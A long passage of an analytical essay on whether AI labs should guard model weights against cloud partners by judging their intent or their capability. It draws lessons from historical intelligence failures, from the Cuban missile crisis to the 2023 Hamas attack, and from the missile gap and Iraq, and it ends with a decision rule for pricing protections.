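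Neither rule targets Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic, because both companies are American. Restricting the rules to foreign owners is already partly a judgment about intent, since it assumes that domestic owners are not the main danger to national security. A lab cannot rely on nationality in the same way, because its closest competitor may be a company in its own country.

A lab deciding whether to put its weights in a partner's data centre is in much the same position as a government deciding whether to share a secret. The partner has no right to the weights, and the lab cannot take back a copy. This favours the FOCI rule's approach. The lab would start from what any partner could do and apply basic protections, such as encryption and outside audits, to all of them. Evidence of intent would then determine how much more the lab demands. A partner that builds competing models might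 have to accept stricter limits on who can enter the rooms where the lab's models run.

The comparison is less helpful on bargaining power. The government can refuse to share its secrets with a contractor and find another, but few companies have enough computers to run a leading lab's models, and one that dislikes the lab's terms can sell its computing power to someone else.

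## Can hostile intent be read in time? The record of estimates that failed

A lab that demands more of a partner only when it sees signs of hostility must see those signs in time. Governments have had far more practice at this than any company, and they have spies, satellites and intercepted messages, but they have still made terrible mistakes. Official inquiries have traced in some detail how these happened.

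| Case | What the other side could do | What officials thought it wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Ship nuclear missiles to the island | To protect Cuba without provoking the United States | The Soviet Union installed missiles |
| Israel, 1973 | Attack on two fronts, but not win an all-out war | To avoid a war it would lose | Egypt and Syria attacked |
| Falkland Islands, 1982 | Seize the islands easily | To try diplomatic and economic pressure first | Argentina invaded |
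| Israel, 2023 | Much more than the Israeli army believed | To govern Gaza and avoid a full war | Hamas attacked |

### Cuba: the right motive and the wrong forecast

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union sharply increased its weapons deliveries to Fidel Castro's communist government in Cuba. On 19 September American intelligence agencies issued their agreed view in Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). They recognised that medium-range missiles on the island would give the Soviet Union a "considerable military advantage", but thought that installing them would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would require Soviet leaders to accept far more risk than they had before. The agencies concluded that the Soviets mainly wanted to protect Castro from an American invasion.

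On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites in Cuba. Four days later analysts had counted eight launchers and 16 missiles with a range of 1,020 nautical miles, according to the State Department's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba*. The Soviet Union later said it had delivered 42 missiles. CIA analysts believed it had meant to send 72, according to their memorandum reprinted in the CIA's *The Aftermath*.

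Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimate, defended it two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He explained that his analysts had no direct evidence of missiles, so they had looked at how Soviet leaders behaved in earlier crises and found them cautious. The CIA's inspector general reviewed more than a thousand reports from observers on the ground and found eight that might have pointed to missiles. Kent thought that two or three of these should have raised the alarm, and none had arrived by 19 September. He summed up the mistake by saying that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

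Kent still thought his analysts were right not to assume the worst. He argued that if they reported everything an adversary could do as something it might well do, policymakers would either stop listening or become frightened and make a bad decision. He also took some comfort in the outcome, because the analysts had correctly expected the United States to react fiercely to missiles in Cuba, while Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had misjudged the Americans.

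That defence is weaker than it looks, because predicting Khrushchev's decision meant predicting what he would believe about the Americans. Smith (2007) points out in *The Perils of Analysis* that the analysts assumed Soviet leaders knew how angry Americans were about Castro. Nothing in Kent's article suggests that anyone checked this assumption. Khrushchev in fact calculated that the United States would not dare to act once the missiles were working.

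Smith adds that Khrushchev's main worry was an American invasion of Cuba, and that the missiles' wider military value came second. So Kent's analysts had identified the Soviet motive correctly, but they went wrong because they did not see that Khrushchev might think missiles would serve it. A lab can make the same error about a cloud company. It may correctly believe that the company cares only about profit and still not know whether the company's executives think stealing a model would be profitable.

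President Kennedy's advisory board on foreign intelligence was less forgiving than Kent. In its report of February 1963, which the CIA also reprints, the board blamed poor intelligence coverage of Cuba, analysts' rigid view that the Soviets would not take the risk, and an unimaginative reading of the clues. It listed 35 clues from the months before the missiles were discovered, though it admitted it had the benefit of hindsight. It also noticed that the analysts had warned in the body of the estimate of the need to examine the possibility of missiles carefully, a warning they left out of the conclusions.

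American officials had also made the missiles harder to find. On 8 September a U-2 flown by Nationalist China went down over the Chinese mainland. The Secretary of State, worried about losing another over Cuba, objected to a long flight that the CIA had proposed, and the agency split it into four shorter ones. This change and cloud cover delayed the next successful flight until 26 September. Holland, in *The Politics of Postmortems*, writes that the White House and State Department had in effect ordered the CIA to cut back its flights just as the missiles were arriving. A lab that put off inspecting a partner's data centre to avoid causing offence would be doing something similar.

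One senior official, CIA director John McCone, did get it right. He told colleagues on 10 August that he expected the Soviets to install missiles, and he held to this view when early photographs showed none. But he had little evidence that his own analysts lacked, and some who heard him said later that his arguments were unconvincing. Somebody in a large organisation will often have the right hunch about an adversary, but it is hard to tell beforehand which hunch is right.

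### Egypt and Syria: intent inferred from capability

Israeli intelligence in 1973 relied on a theory known as the "conception". It held that Egypt would not go to war until its air force could strike deep inside Israel and cripple the main airfields, and that Syria would attack only together with Egypt. The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry into the war, put "obdurate adherence" to this theory first among the reasons for the intelligence failure.

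The theory about Egypt's intentions rested on evidence about its capabilities. In the usual account, as Shalom (2024) describes it, key military figures reasoned that Egypt would not start a war because it could not carry out the necessary bombing. They were right that Egypt could not defeat Israel, but they missed its plan for a more limited war. David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, explains in Engelsberg Ideas' *The making of an intelligence failure* that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, also knew he could not win outright. Sadat aimed to recover land lost in 1967 and improve his position in peace negotiations.

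This complicates estimating capability and intent separately and then combining them, as in Singer's formula. The Israelis' low opinion of Egypt's air force had already lowered their estimate of Egypt's intent, so the same judgement counted twice. A lab would reason the same way if it decided that a cloud company would never try to steal its weights because the company could not keep the theft secret. The company might need secrecy only until it had trained its next model.

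American analysts understood why Sadat might fight a war he expected to lose, but they failed to apply that understanding. In a May 1973 estimate quoted in the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013), they wrote that if Egypt did attack, it would do so "in spite of the military consequences". Yet on 6 October, the day the war began, American intelligence agencies were still reporting that a military initiative "makes little sense" for Egypt.

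An official American review in December 1973 described the intelligence before that October's Arab-Israeli war as "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate". On 29 September, for example, the CIA had circulated a report of a Syrian plan to attack the Golan Heights with at least four divisions along an 80-kilometre front. But almost everything the analysts saw was consistent with a bluff as well as an attack. Sadat had been threatening war for two years without starting one, and the troop movements looked like exercises both armies had held before. Egypt had encouraged this reading by repeatedly calling up its reserves and sending them home.

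Israeli military intelligence also thought little of Sadat. The scholar Ofer Israeli recounts that its profile called him "narrow-minded" and "a mediocre statesman". Sadat had been planning for war since the autumn of 1972, so the Israelis had nearly a year to discover his decision before the war began.

On 5 October 1973, with the Egyptian and Syrian armies deployed in unprecedented strength, Israel's chief of military intelligence, Eliyahu Zeira, reviewed several things that puzzled him, including rare Soviet ship movements. He concluded that the likelihood of war was "low and even lower than low", as quoted by Ynet. At about 4.30 the next morning, he received a detailed warning that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. He expected the attack at six in the evening, but it came at two in the afternoon. The war killed about 2,656 Israeli soldiers, according to the Israel State Archives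 (2023).

Nine and a half hours' warning was far too little, because most of Israel's army were reservists who had to be called up. Zeira had promised enough warning for an orderly call-up, and the Agranat Commission found that he had no grounds for such an absolute promise. The army had trusted it so completely that it had no proper plan for the regular forces to hold off both enemies alone. The misjudgement of Sadat did so much damage because the defence depended on judging him correctly.

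The commission thought that the chief of staff should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of the week, to keep Israel's forces in proportion to those facing them. By the morning of 5 October he should have recommended a large one, "even assuming that the enemy's intentions were still not clear". On this view, the presence of two armies ready to attack justified a call-up even if he could not tell whether Sadat was bluffing.

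### The Falklands: a decision not yet taken

In Cuba and the Middle East, analysts failed to discover decisions that foreign leaders had already made. British officials faced a harder problem in 1982, because Argentina's military government seems to have decided only in the last days of March to invade the Falkland Islands, which it did on 2 April.

Argentina had long claimed the Falkland Islands, which Britain governed from 8,000 miles away and defended with a small force of Royal Marines. Nobody doubted that Argentina could take them. In July 1981 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for ministers, judged that Argentina would prefer peaceful means and would probably begin with diplomatic and economic pressure. It also cautioned that Argentina might use force swiftly and without warning if it lost hope of a peaceful transfer. The committee did not complete another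 full assessment before Argentina invaded, starting a war in which about 900 people died.

The official inquiry, led by Lord Franks, concluded in January 1983 that the government could not have foreseen when Argentina would invade and did not deserve blame for its decision to do so. But it criticised the intelligence machinery as too passive. Analysts may have given too much weight to secret reports, which were fairly reassuring, and too little to Argentine diplomacy and newspapers, which showed the change of mood more clearly. The former prime minister James Callaghan complained that after painting a splendid picture for 338 paragraphs, Franks had "chucked a bucket of whitewash over it". Callaghan was hardly neutral, since his own government had secretly sent a submarine and two frigates towards the islands during a period of tension in 1977.

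Even if Franks was too kind to ministers, his finding about timing matters. Kent distinguished between facts that somebody knows but is hiding and matters that nobody knows because nobody has decided them yet. Better spying helps only with hidden facts. Commercial partners are likely to pose the second problem, since executives who have no thought of stealing a model this year may change their minds next year.

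The Falklands case also suggests that officials may give a supposedly unlikely attacker low priority and so watch it less closely. *Intelligence, Policy, and the Mandate* (Abdalla and Davies, 2021) notes that reviews of intelligence failures "from Iraq to the Falklands" have repeatedly found that the subject had a low priority beforehand. It cites Richard Betts's suggestion that one could almost predict where failures will occur from a list of intelligence priorities, because agencies are most likely to fail on whatever is at the bottom. A lab that ranks threats by intent will put its friendly partners at the bottom of its list, so it will collect the least evidence on whether they are still friendly, even though it relies most on that judgement.

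### Hamas: the plan that officials read and dismissed

The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israeli officers had obtained Hamas's plan for the 7 October attack more than a year before it happened. The document was about 40 pages long and code-named "Jericho Wall". In July 2023 an Israeli analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

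Omand writes that senior officials dismissed such signs as posturing, meant to keep up Hamas fighters' morale and irritate the Israeli army. They believed Hamas had neither the capability nor the intent for a major attack, so they issued no warning and made no plan to meet one. On the day, attackers from Gaza killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

In February 2025, the Israeli army published inquiries into its own failures over the Hamas attack of October 2023. Investigators found that the army had believed that Hamas was more interested in governing Gaza than in fighting and that Israel had deterred it from a full war. The army had also badly underestimated what Hamas could do. Planners had expected, at worst, a ground attack through up to eight points on the border, but Hamas had prepared more than 60 routes. Intelligence gathered afterwards suggested that Hamas had come close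 to launching the attack three times before and had postponed it. An outside panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman later judged some of the inquiries inadequate, but it too described a long-standing failure.

As in 1973, each mistake made the other harder to notice. Officers who thought Hamas could not carry out such a plan had reason to see it as a fantasy. If they also thought Hamas did not want a war, they had little reason to reassess what it could do. The stolen document did not persuade them, even though it was about as direct as evidence of intent can be.

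Omand suspects that the deeper failure lay with the Israeli cabinet and its strategy towards Gaza. He warns against a political climate in which people accept that the worst cannot happen "because the policy is that it cannot happen". A lab that has signed a ten-year contract with a cloud company may be in a similar position. If its executives concluded that they could not trust the cloud company, they would have to rethink much of the business, which gives them a strong reason not to look for evidence against it.

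### How unusual are such failures?

Famous failures make analysts seem wrong more often than they are, because nobody holds an inquiry when analysts correctly predict that an attack won't happen. Kent claimed that formal American estimates had correctly predicted the other side's behaviour in hundreds of cases. The US government also read Russia's intent correctly before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

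A good overall record offers limited reassurance, however, because most countries do not attack their neighbours on most days, so an analyst who always predicts peace will nearly always be right. The same applies to cloud companies. Habryka guessed that there was about a 6 per cent chance that any of Anthropic's three providers would think a theft worth attempting in the next year. If that is right, a prediction that none will try has a 94 per cent chance of being correct for the year. But if the risk stays the same, the chance of at least one attempt within five years is about 27 per cent.

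### What officials look at

In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo tried to explain why leaders and intelligence agencies judge an adversary's intentions differently. She argues that both pay attention selectively. Leaders trust evidence that is vivid and fits what they already believe, especially their own impressions from meetings. Intelligence agencies concentrate on the adversary's military forces because they have the staff and methods to count them.

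Her best-known example of a leader's misplaced confidence is Neville Chamberlain. After meeting Adolf Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon", but six months later Hitler's troops marched into Prague.

Yarhi-Milo's account of agencies fits Israel in 1973, where military intelligence judged Sadat's plans largely by his shortage of aircraft. It fits Cuba less well, because Kent's analysts relied mainly on Soviet leaders' past behavior. Her detailed studies cover only three cases, so exceptions are not surprising.

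If AI companies behave similarly, a lab's chief executive will judge a cloud company by the people who negotiate for it, while the security team will judge it by the controls on its servers. The chief executive's impression of those few people may be accurate, but they may leave the company before the contract ends, and they may know very little about what its engineers do.

### Can anyone know another's intentions?

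Sebastian Rosato, another political scientist, went further in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), arguing that a great power can never be confident that another's intentions are peaceful. Governments can conceal what they intend, so others must rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a country is a democracy, what weapons it buys, which institutions it joins and how it has behaved. Rosato argued that each of these kinds of evidence is compatible with both good and bad intentions. Future intentions are even harder to judge, because leaders and circumstances change.

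Four scholars replied in the same journal. Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd objected that Rosato had set the standard too high. They argued that a state can learn something useful from another's actions without becoming confident of its intentions, and that what it learns should affect its policy. Mark Haas and John Owen defended ideology and domestic politics as better guides to intentions than Rosato allowed. Rosato was not persuaded that any of this evidence reduces uncertainty much.

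Suppose a lab thinks there is a 6 per cent chance that a partner plans to steal its weights, and asks the partner to accept outside audits. Suppose also that 90 per cent of honest partners would agree, but only 30 per cent of dishonest ones. If the partner agrees, the chance that it is planning a theft falls to about 2 per cent. If a planned theft would certainly succeed and would cost $5 billion, the expected loss falls from $300 million to roughly $100 million. The lab can then sensibly spend less on guarding against this partner, as the critics argue, but it would be unwise to spend nothing.

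Rosato in effect doubts that honest and dishonest partners behave so differently. If 85 per cent of dishonest partners would also agree to the audits, perhaps because they expect to fool the auditors, a partner's agreement lowers the chance that it is dishonest only from 6 per cent to 5.7 per cent. How much a lab can learn about a partner therefore depends on how well its tests, such as the costly signals discussed earlier, separate dishonest companies from honest ones.

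The critics have the stronger argument about policy, because a lab has to decide how much to spend and can do so without certainty. But excluding a partner from a security commitment removes the whole promise. A fall from 6 per cent to 2 per cent is a good reason to relax some precautions, but a much weaker reason to exclude the partner.

### From governments to cloud companies

Rosato was writing about states, which have no court above them to make them tell the truth or keep their word. An American lab and an American cloud company share a legal system. Their contract can require inspections and reports of break-ins or changes of ownership. Israel could not send auditors to Egyptian army headquarters. If the two companies go to court, a judge can order them to hand over internal emails. Employees also move between companies, and some of them talk. A stolen model is of little use unless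 engineers work with it, and any engineer who knows where it came from could become a witness.

These advantages make a company's intentions easier to investigate than a government's, but they are most useful after something has gone wrong. A lab usually needs some sign of wrongdoing before a court will help it search a partner's files, and by then the partner may have had a copy of the weights for months.

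In other respects a lab is worse off than the governments that failed. It cannot lawfully tap its partner's telephones or recruit spies on the partner's board. It may also have far fewer visible preparations to observe. The Soviet Union had to ship its missiles to Cuba in packages about 68 feet long, in ships with unusually large hatches, and the construction sites were visible from the air. Egypt had to bring an army up to the Suez Canal. These preparations gave the other side a chance to react even if it had misread the intent behind them, and the Agranat Commission thought that Israel should have reacted to the armies alone.

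A cloud company that already hosts a model would not have to move anything into position before stealing the weights. From outside, it could look exactly the same whether or not it was about to steal them.

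## Does judging by capability err less? The record of estimates that failed

Planning against what an adversary can do would have prevented Israel's mistake about Sadat, but this approach also has a bad record. American officials spent the late 1950s preparing for Soviet bombers and missiles that mostly did not exist. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of weapons that Iraq no longer had. In 2022 many experts expected the Russian army to take Kyiv within days.

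People usually remember these cases, correctly, as failures to judge capability. In most of them, officials could not see what capabilities an adversary had, so they relied on a theory about what it must want.

### The bomber gap

At an air display in 1955, the Soviet Union showed a new heavy bomber, which Americans called the Bison. Ten aircraft flew past the reviewing stand and then apparently returned in a different formation, so observers thought they had seen at least 20. Analysts allowed for aircraft under repair and reasoned that the Soviet air force might own as many as 40. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, those ten were probably the only Bisons in existence.

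In March 1956 American intelligence agencies forecast that by mid-1959 the Soviet Union would have about 400 Bison and 300 Bear heavy bombers. It built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service, so the forecast was more than three times the actual number. In 1954, before the display, analysts had less evidence but came closer, predicting only about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959.

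The analysts called their 1956 forecast an estimate of "gross capabilities", but they admitted that it also rested on judgements of what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They expected those leaders to want to destroy American nuclear forces, mainly with aircraft, and therefore to build a great many bombers. They also warned that the Soviet Union might concentrate on missiles instead, which it did.

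Any forecast of capability is weakened by its reliance on judgments about intent. An adversary's current capability depends on what it already has, but what it will be able to do in three years depends partly on what it decides to buy.

The scare led the Eisenhower administration to speed up B-52 production, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. In July 1956 U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet bomber bases, and the photographs showed no Bisons at any of them. This helped the White House turn down Air Force requests for still more B-52s. The forecasts took longer to come down. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son while he worked at the White House, compares two of them. In 1957 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers by 1960. In 1958 they lowered that estimate to 100 to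 200.

### The missile gap

By then Americans were more worried about missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In December the agencies estimated that it could have 500 such missiles ready for use by some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961. They approved a lower forecast in February 1960, which a CIA history reprinted by Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, sets beside the true figures:

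| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140 to 200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250 to 350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350 to 450 | 640 |

The forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high.

The analysts knew a good deal about the missile itself from tracking its test flights and from photographs of the test range, but very little about how many the Soviet Union was making or where it was putting them. In a briefing note from February 1961, which the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) reproduces, Sherman Kent called the evidence on these points "fragmentary and equivocal". He wrote that the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but the threat was too serious for them to stay silent.

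They therefore decided that launch sites might exist despite the lack of evidence for them. They assumed a large, steady build-up because Soviet industry could manage one and the missiles seemed so valuable to Soviet strategy. The CIA later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of these cumbersome missiles while they worked on better ones.

Some of the evidence had suggested that the Soviet missile programme was small. A panel of missile experts had expected 30 to 40 Soviet test flights by July 1959, but by late August it knew of only 25. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, worked out that a large programme would need hundreds of thousands of construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of them. In early 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range.

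Air Force generals replied that the agencies were missing the critical evidence. Their intelligence chief also believed that the Soviet Union wanted decisive military superiority, and this led him to forecast 640 launchers for 1963. The Army and Navy made much lower forecasts, and Bird and Bird point out that the Air Force stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but started from different assumptions, so they forecast intercontinental missiles more accurately, though they did poorly on shorter-range missiles.

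Congress debated whether to judge the Soviet Union by capability or by intent. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, testified that there was no missile gap, because the agencies now looked at what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson, who chaired a hearing the following week, demanded to know why the standard had changed. The estimates based on intent were lower but still far too high. The first fully successful spy satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. With better photographs, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in September 1961.

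Meanwhile, the Soviet successes of 1957 had prompted the United States to start or speed up about a dozen weapons programmes at once. The United States was ahead in missiles by 1961 and probably by 1959. Nobody can say exactly how much money it wasted, since it would have built some missiles anyway. But Johnson, by then president, said in 1967 that the country had been building things it did not need.

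### Team B

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, study intelligence agencies' secret evidence on Soviet forces and write rival estimates. Their most influential panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes, forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235. The panel also suggested that the Soviet navy might already have deployed a new way of detecting submarines without using sound, although it had found no evidence that one existed.

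Team B, Pipes's panel, is a standard example of worst-case thinking, but it reasoned from Soviet intentions rather than weapons counts. It complained that the CIA relied too much on hard data from satellites and too little on what Soviet leaders wanted, which it took to be global dominance. Its defenders say, with some justification, that it saw more clearly than the CIA that Soviet generals were planning to fight and win a nuclear war. But its view of Soviet aims led it to expect twice as many bombers as the Soviets built.

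### Iraq: what Saddam wanted and what he had

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. They concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The agencies had little recent evidence from inside Iraq. They assumed that Saddam Hussein, who had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, still had such weapons, and in effect they required proof that he did not. Most of the agencies thought the aluminium tubes Iraq tried to buy were for enriching uranium,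 but they were for ordinary rockets. Analysts attributed the lack of other evidence to Iraq's skill at concealment.

Lord Butler's 2004 British inquiry found that analysts were also overreacting to an earlier mistake. Western agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and afterwards they leaned towards worst-case estimates. Butler saw a risk that these estimates would lose their caveats and become accepted wisdom.

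The inspectors believed that Saddam hoped to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. The agencies were therefore partly right about what he wanted, but they wrongly treated that desire as evidence of what he had. A lab that trusts its cloud provider could make the reverse mistake by treating the provider's good intentions as evidence that the provider's employees could not reach the weights.

*The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) cites Jervis's study of the Iraq case to argue that a judgement can be wrong without being unreasonable. Saddam had hidden weapons before, and in 2002 he behaved much as he would have if he were hiding them again. This made it reasonable for the agencies to suspect him, but their confidence is harder to defend.

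### Ukraine: the right motive and the wrong army

In late 2021 American intelligence agencies publicly warned that Russia might invade Ukraine. The warning was correct, but they misjudged how the invasion would go. According to Georgetown University (2024), Western intelligence expected Kyiv to fall within 48 to 72 hours, but Russia never took the city. The Bulwark's *How Did the Experts Get Ukraine So Wrong?* quotes a similar forecast from November 2021, in which scholars at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote that Russian forces could overrun Kyiv "in a matter of hours".

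In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a CSIS study of the failure, Cohen and O'Brien (2024) found that experts had, with remarkable certainty, grossly overestimated the Russian army and dismissed Ukraine's chances of resisting.

This is the clearest case of an error that came from counting. Russia had about 900,000 troops on active duty to Ukraine's 209,000, and 1,857 combat aircraft to Ukraine's 160. But it had gathered only about 175,000 troops on the border, for a front roughly 1,000 kilometres long. In his foreword to the study, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Documentation* (2024), the historian Hew Strachan says it is reasonable to begin with numbers because they can be fairly exact. But their exactness gives them more influence than will and morale, which nobody can count. Analysts also paid far more attention to Russia than to Ukraine. Britain had been training Ukrainian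 soldiers for years, but the trainers' reports went into a separate file that more senior officials did not see.

Strachan's point applies to companies too. A cloud company may employ thousands of engineers who could copy a model, but some might refuse or report the order. A lab that counts only skills and access will overrate what the company could do in practice.

People who overrate an enemy may spend too little on defence rather than too much, as happened with Ukraine. Cohen and O'Brien write that pessimism restricted military aid before the invasion, because there seemed little point in arming a country that was expected to lose quickly. A lab could likewise despair of stopping state hackers and leave out protections that would have stopped some of them.

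Not everyone judges the experts so harshly. *Start with the Political*, a War on the Rocks article published two months into the war, agreed that the Russian army had performed much worse than most analysts expected but warned against simple conclusions about Russian power as a whole. Strachan himself concedes that some of the forecasts had begun to look better by 2024.

### Planning without naming an enemy

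In 2001 the Pentagon turned to capabilities-based planning, which tested whether a large organisation could plan without deciding whom it was planning against. The early signs were poor. In 2005 Goss, who favoured the method, observed that the department's main strategy documents set it as a goal without defining it or explaining how to do it.

The defence analyst Michael Fitzsimmons argued in 2007 that the method could not set priorities unless planners named an enemy. If a planner can afford either aircraft that hunt submarines or armoured vehicles that survive roadside bombs, but not both, the choice depends on whether the country is more likely to fight China or insurgents. A planner who refuses to discuss enemies has no way to choose. Davis wanted planners to test their forces against many possible wars, but they would still have to decide how much each war should count.

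Goss describes a 2002 exercise in which planners met to work out the Pentagon's role in responding to attacks on the United States. They could not agree on which attacks were most likely, so they settled on nine very broad ones, such as "attack on a port", and added variations to each, but made little progress. Goss blamed the use of fixed scenarios and offered capabilities-based planning as the remedy. But the planners lacked a shared view of what terrorists were likely to do, and Goss's own method includes a judgement of likelihood.

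In 2003 the Pentagon set up a process to choose new capabilities. Five years later the US Government Accountability Office found that the process had approved virtually every proposal. The process therefore did little to set priorities. By 2018 the Pentagon was again naming its main rivals, China and Russia, in its defence strategy. These events do not prove that the method was at fault, because the armed services had their own reasons to approve one another's projects, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan took up much of the attention and money that might have gone into planning for an uncertain future.

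### Comparing the two records

Counting failures on each side cannot settle the argument, because the famous ones are a biased sample. Governments hold large inquiries when an attack surprises them but seldom when they have exaggerated a threat, as RAND's *A Perilous Dialogue of Pessimists* (2004) points out. The false warning about Iraq may have been the first to receive that kind of scrutiny. Abdalla and Davies add that the people who run most inquiries come from the policy world, which may share the blame for the failures.

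Even a true error rate would not help much, because it would not show how serious the errors were. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues predicted war, and he told them they were wrong. "I was only wrong twice," he said. He missed both world wars, although at one forecast a year he was right about 96 per cent of the time.

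Some errors are never discovered, because the outcome doesn't always show whether an estimate was right. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy calls it off because it has lost surprise, their correct warning will look like a false alarm. Similarly, a lab that guards its weights against a cloud provider and suffers no theft may never learn whether the protection prevented one or wasted money.

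The two methods tend to produce different errors. A planner who defends against everyone able to attack does not rely on anyone's goodwill, so a change in an adversary's intentions cannot surprise them. They usually err by paying for defences against attacks that nobody was planning. A planner who defends only against likely attackers saves money in most years but is occasionally taken by surprise. Both patterns have exceptions. Pipes's panel judged the Soviet Union by its aims and exaggerated the threat, while the Israeli army was surprised in 2023 partly because it had underrated what Hamas could do.

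Betts argued that no reform would end intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it, and reforms decay. In a later book, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *In Print* (2007), Betts observed that experts usually predict better than other people but may do worse in unusual situations, and surprise attacks are unusual.

Betts thought that assuming the worst solves old problems but creates new ones, such as false alarms. Israel's commanders thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than they did that October. No attack came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, complained that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers who had been right that month. The false alarm thus contributed to the surprise in October. Executives may likewise stop listening to a security team that warns them every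 few months about a friendly cloud company.

If some failures will always get through, it matters less which method makes fewer mistakes than which mistakes a lab can afford.

### When surprise costs more than waste

A simple rule, common in decision theory, compares the two costs. A protection is worth buying when

chance of an attempt × reduction in the attempt's chance of success × loss from a theft > cost of the protection.

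Suppose, using invented figures, that a theft of the weights would cost the lab $5 billion, and that a protection costing $50 million a year would cut a cloud provider's chance of stealing them, if it tries, from 90 per cent to 10 per cent. The protection pays for itself if the chance of an attempt in a given year is above 1.25 per cent, since 0.0125 × 0.8 × $5 billion is $50 million.

If Habryka's guess of 6 per cent is about right, the protection prevents an expected loss of $240 million a year, and a lab without it would be $190 million worse off on average. If the true chance is only 0.1 per cent, the protection prevents an expected loss of $4 million, and a lab that buys it wastes $46 million. Wrongly going without the protection therefore costs about four times as much as wrongly buying it.

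The lab still has to judge intent, but only well enough to decide whether the chance is above or below 1.25 per cent. If a theft would cost $50 billion, the threshold falls to 0.125 per cent, and there are very few partners a lab could confidently place below that.

Overspending is also easier to correct than a theft. The United States could turn down orders for bombers once it had photographs of Soviet airfields. A lab that has overestimated a partner can cancel next year's audits, and it loses only what it has already spent on measures such as shielded rooms. If it has underestimated the partner and a copy is stolen, it cannot get the copy back. Waiting for better evidence of a partner's intentions therefore makes sense only if that evidence is likely to arrive before a theft.

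However, a permanent loss can still be limited. A stolen model loses much of its commercial value when better models come out, so a lab may reasonably take more risks with last year's model than with its newest. The danger of misuse lasts longer, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so when it is out of date.

Treating the loss as unlimited would also justify any expense against any threat, however far-fetched, and the lab would repeat the mistake of preparing for 500 missiles. David Omand, in Engelsberg Ideas, recommends planning for "reasonable worst-case scenarios". For a lab, one such scenario might be an executive at a cloud company ordering a small team to copy the weights, but a conspiracy among all the cloud companies would not qualify.

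A lab can use the rule to decide whether a protection is worth its price, but not which one to buy first. Suppose the lab has only $50 million, enough for either the protection against the cloud provider or one against a foreign intelligence service. The second is much less effective, cutting an attempt's chance of success by only 20 percentage points, but there is a 40 per cent chance that the service will try. The second protection prevents an expected loss of $400 million, compared with $240 million for the first, so the lab should buy it first. Fitzsimmons's objection holds here too, because the lab could not have ranked the two without estimating how likely each attacker was to try. If the lab can find another $50 million, the protection against the provider is still worth buying.

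## What compute providers and investors could do, and what they would gain

A lab deciding how much to spend on protection against its cloud provider has to estimate how easily the provider could copy the weights and what the provider would gain from having them. The best public evidence comes from a US government study of partnerships between AI labs and cloud providers, a technical paper that Anthropic wrote with a security company, and the documents Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public.

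### What control of a data centre allows

The owner of a data centre decides who enters the building and keeps the camera footage. Its staff install and repair the machines, replace parts and update the low-level software that starts them up. It also runs the network and usually keeps the logs, so a lab investigating a theft might have to rely on records the thief could edit.

Some of the owner's powers don't require logging in to a machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the paper Habryka cited in the dispute, distinguishes logging in to a customer's machine from using the provider's administrative tools, which can shut a service down, duplicate it or change its security settings. A provider may bar its staff from customers' machines and still let some of them use these tools.

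Encrypting the stored file does not solve the problem, because an ordinary computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Methods exist for calculating with encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic say they are not yet practical for models with hundreds of billions of weights. The weights are therefore readable in memory whenever the model is running, and the server's owner is best placed to read them.

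### What confidential computing prevents
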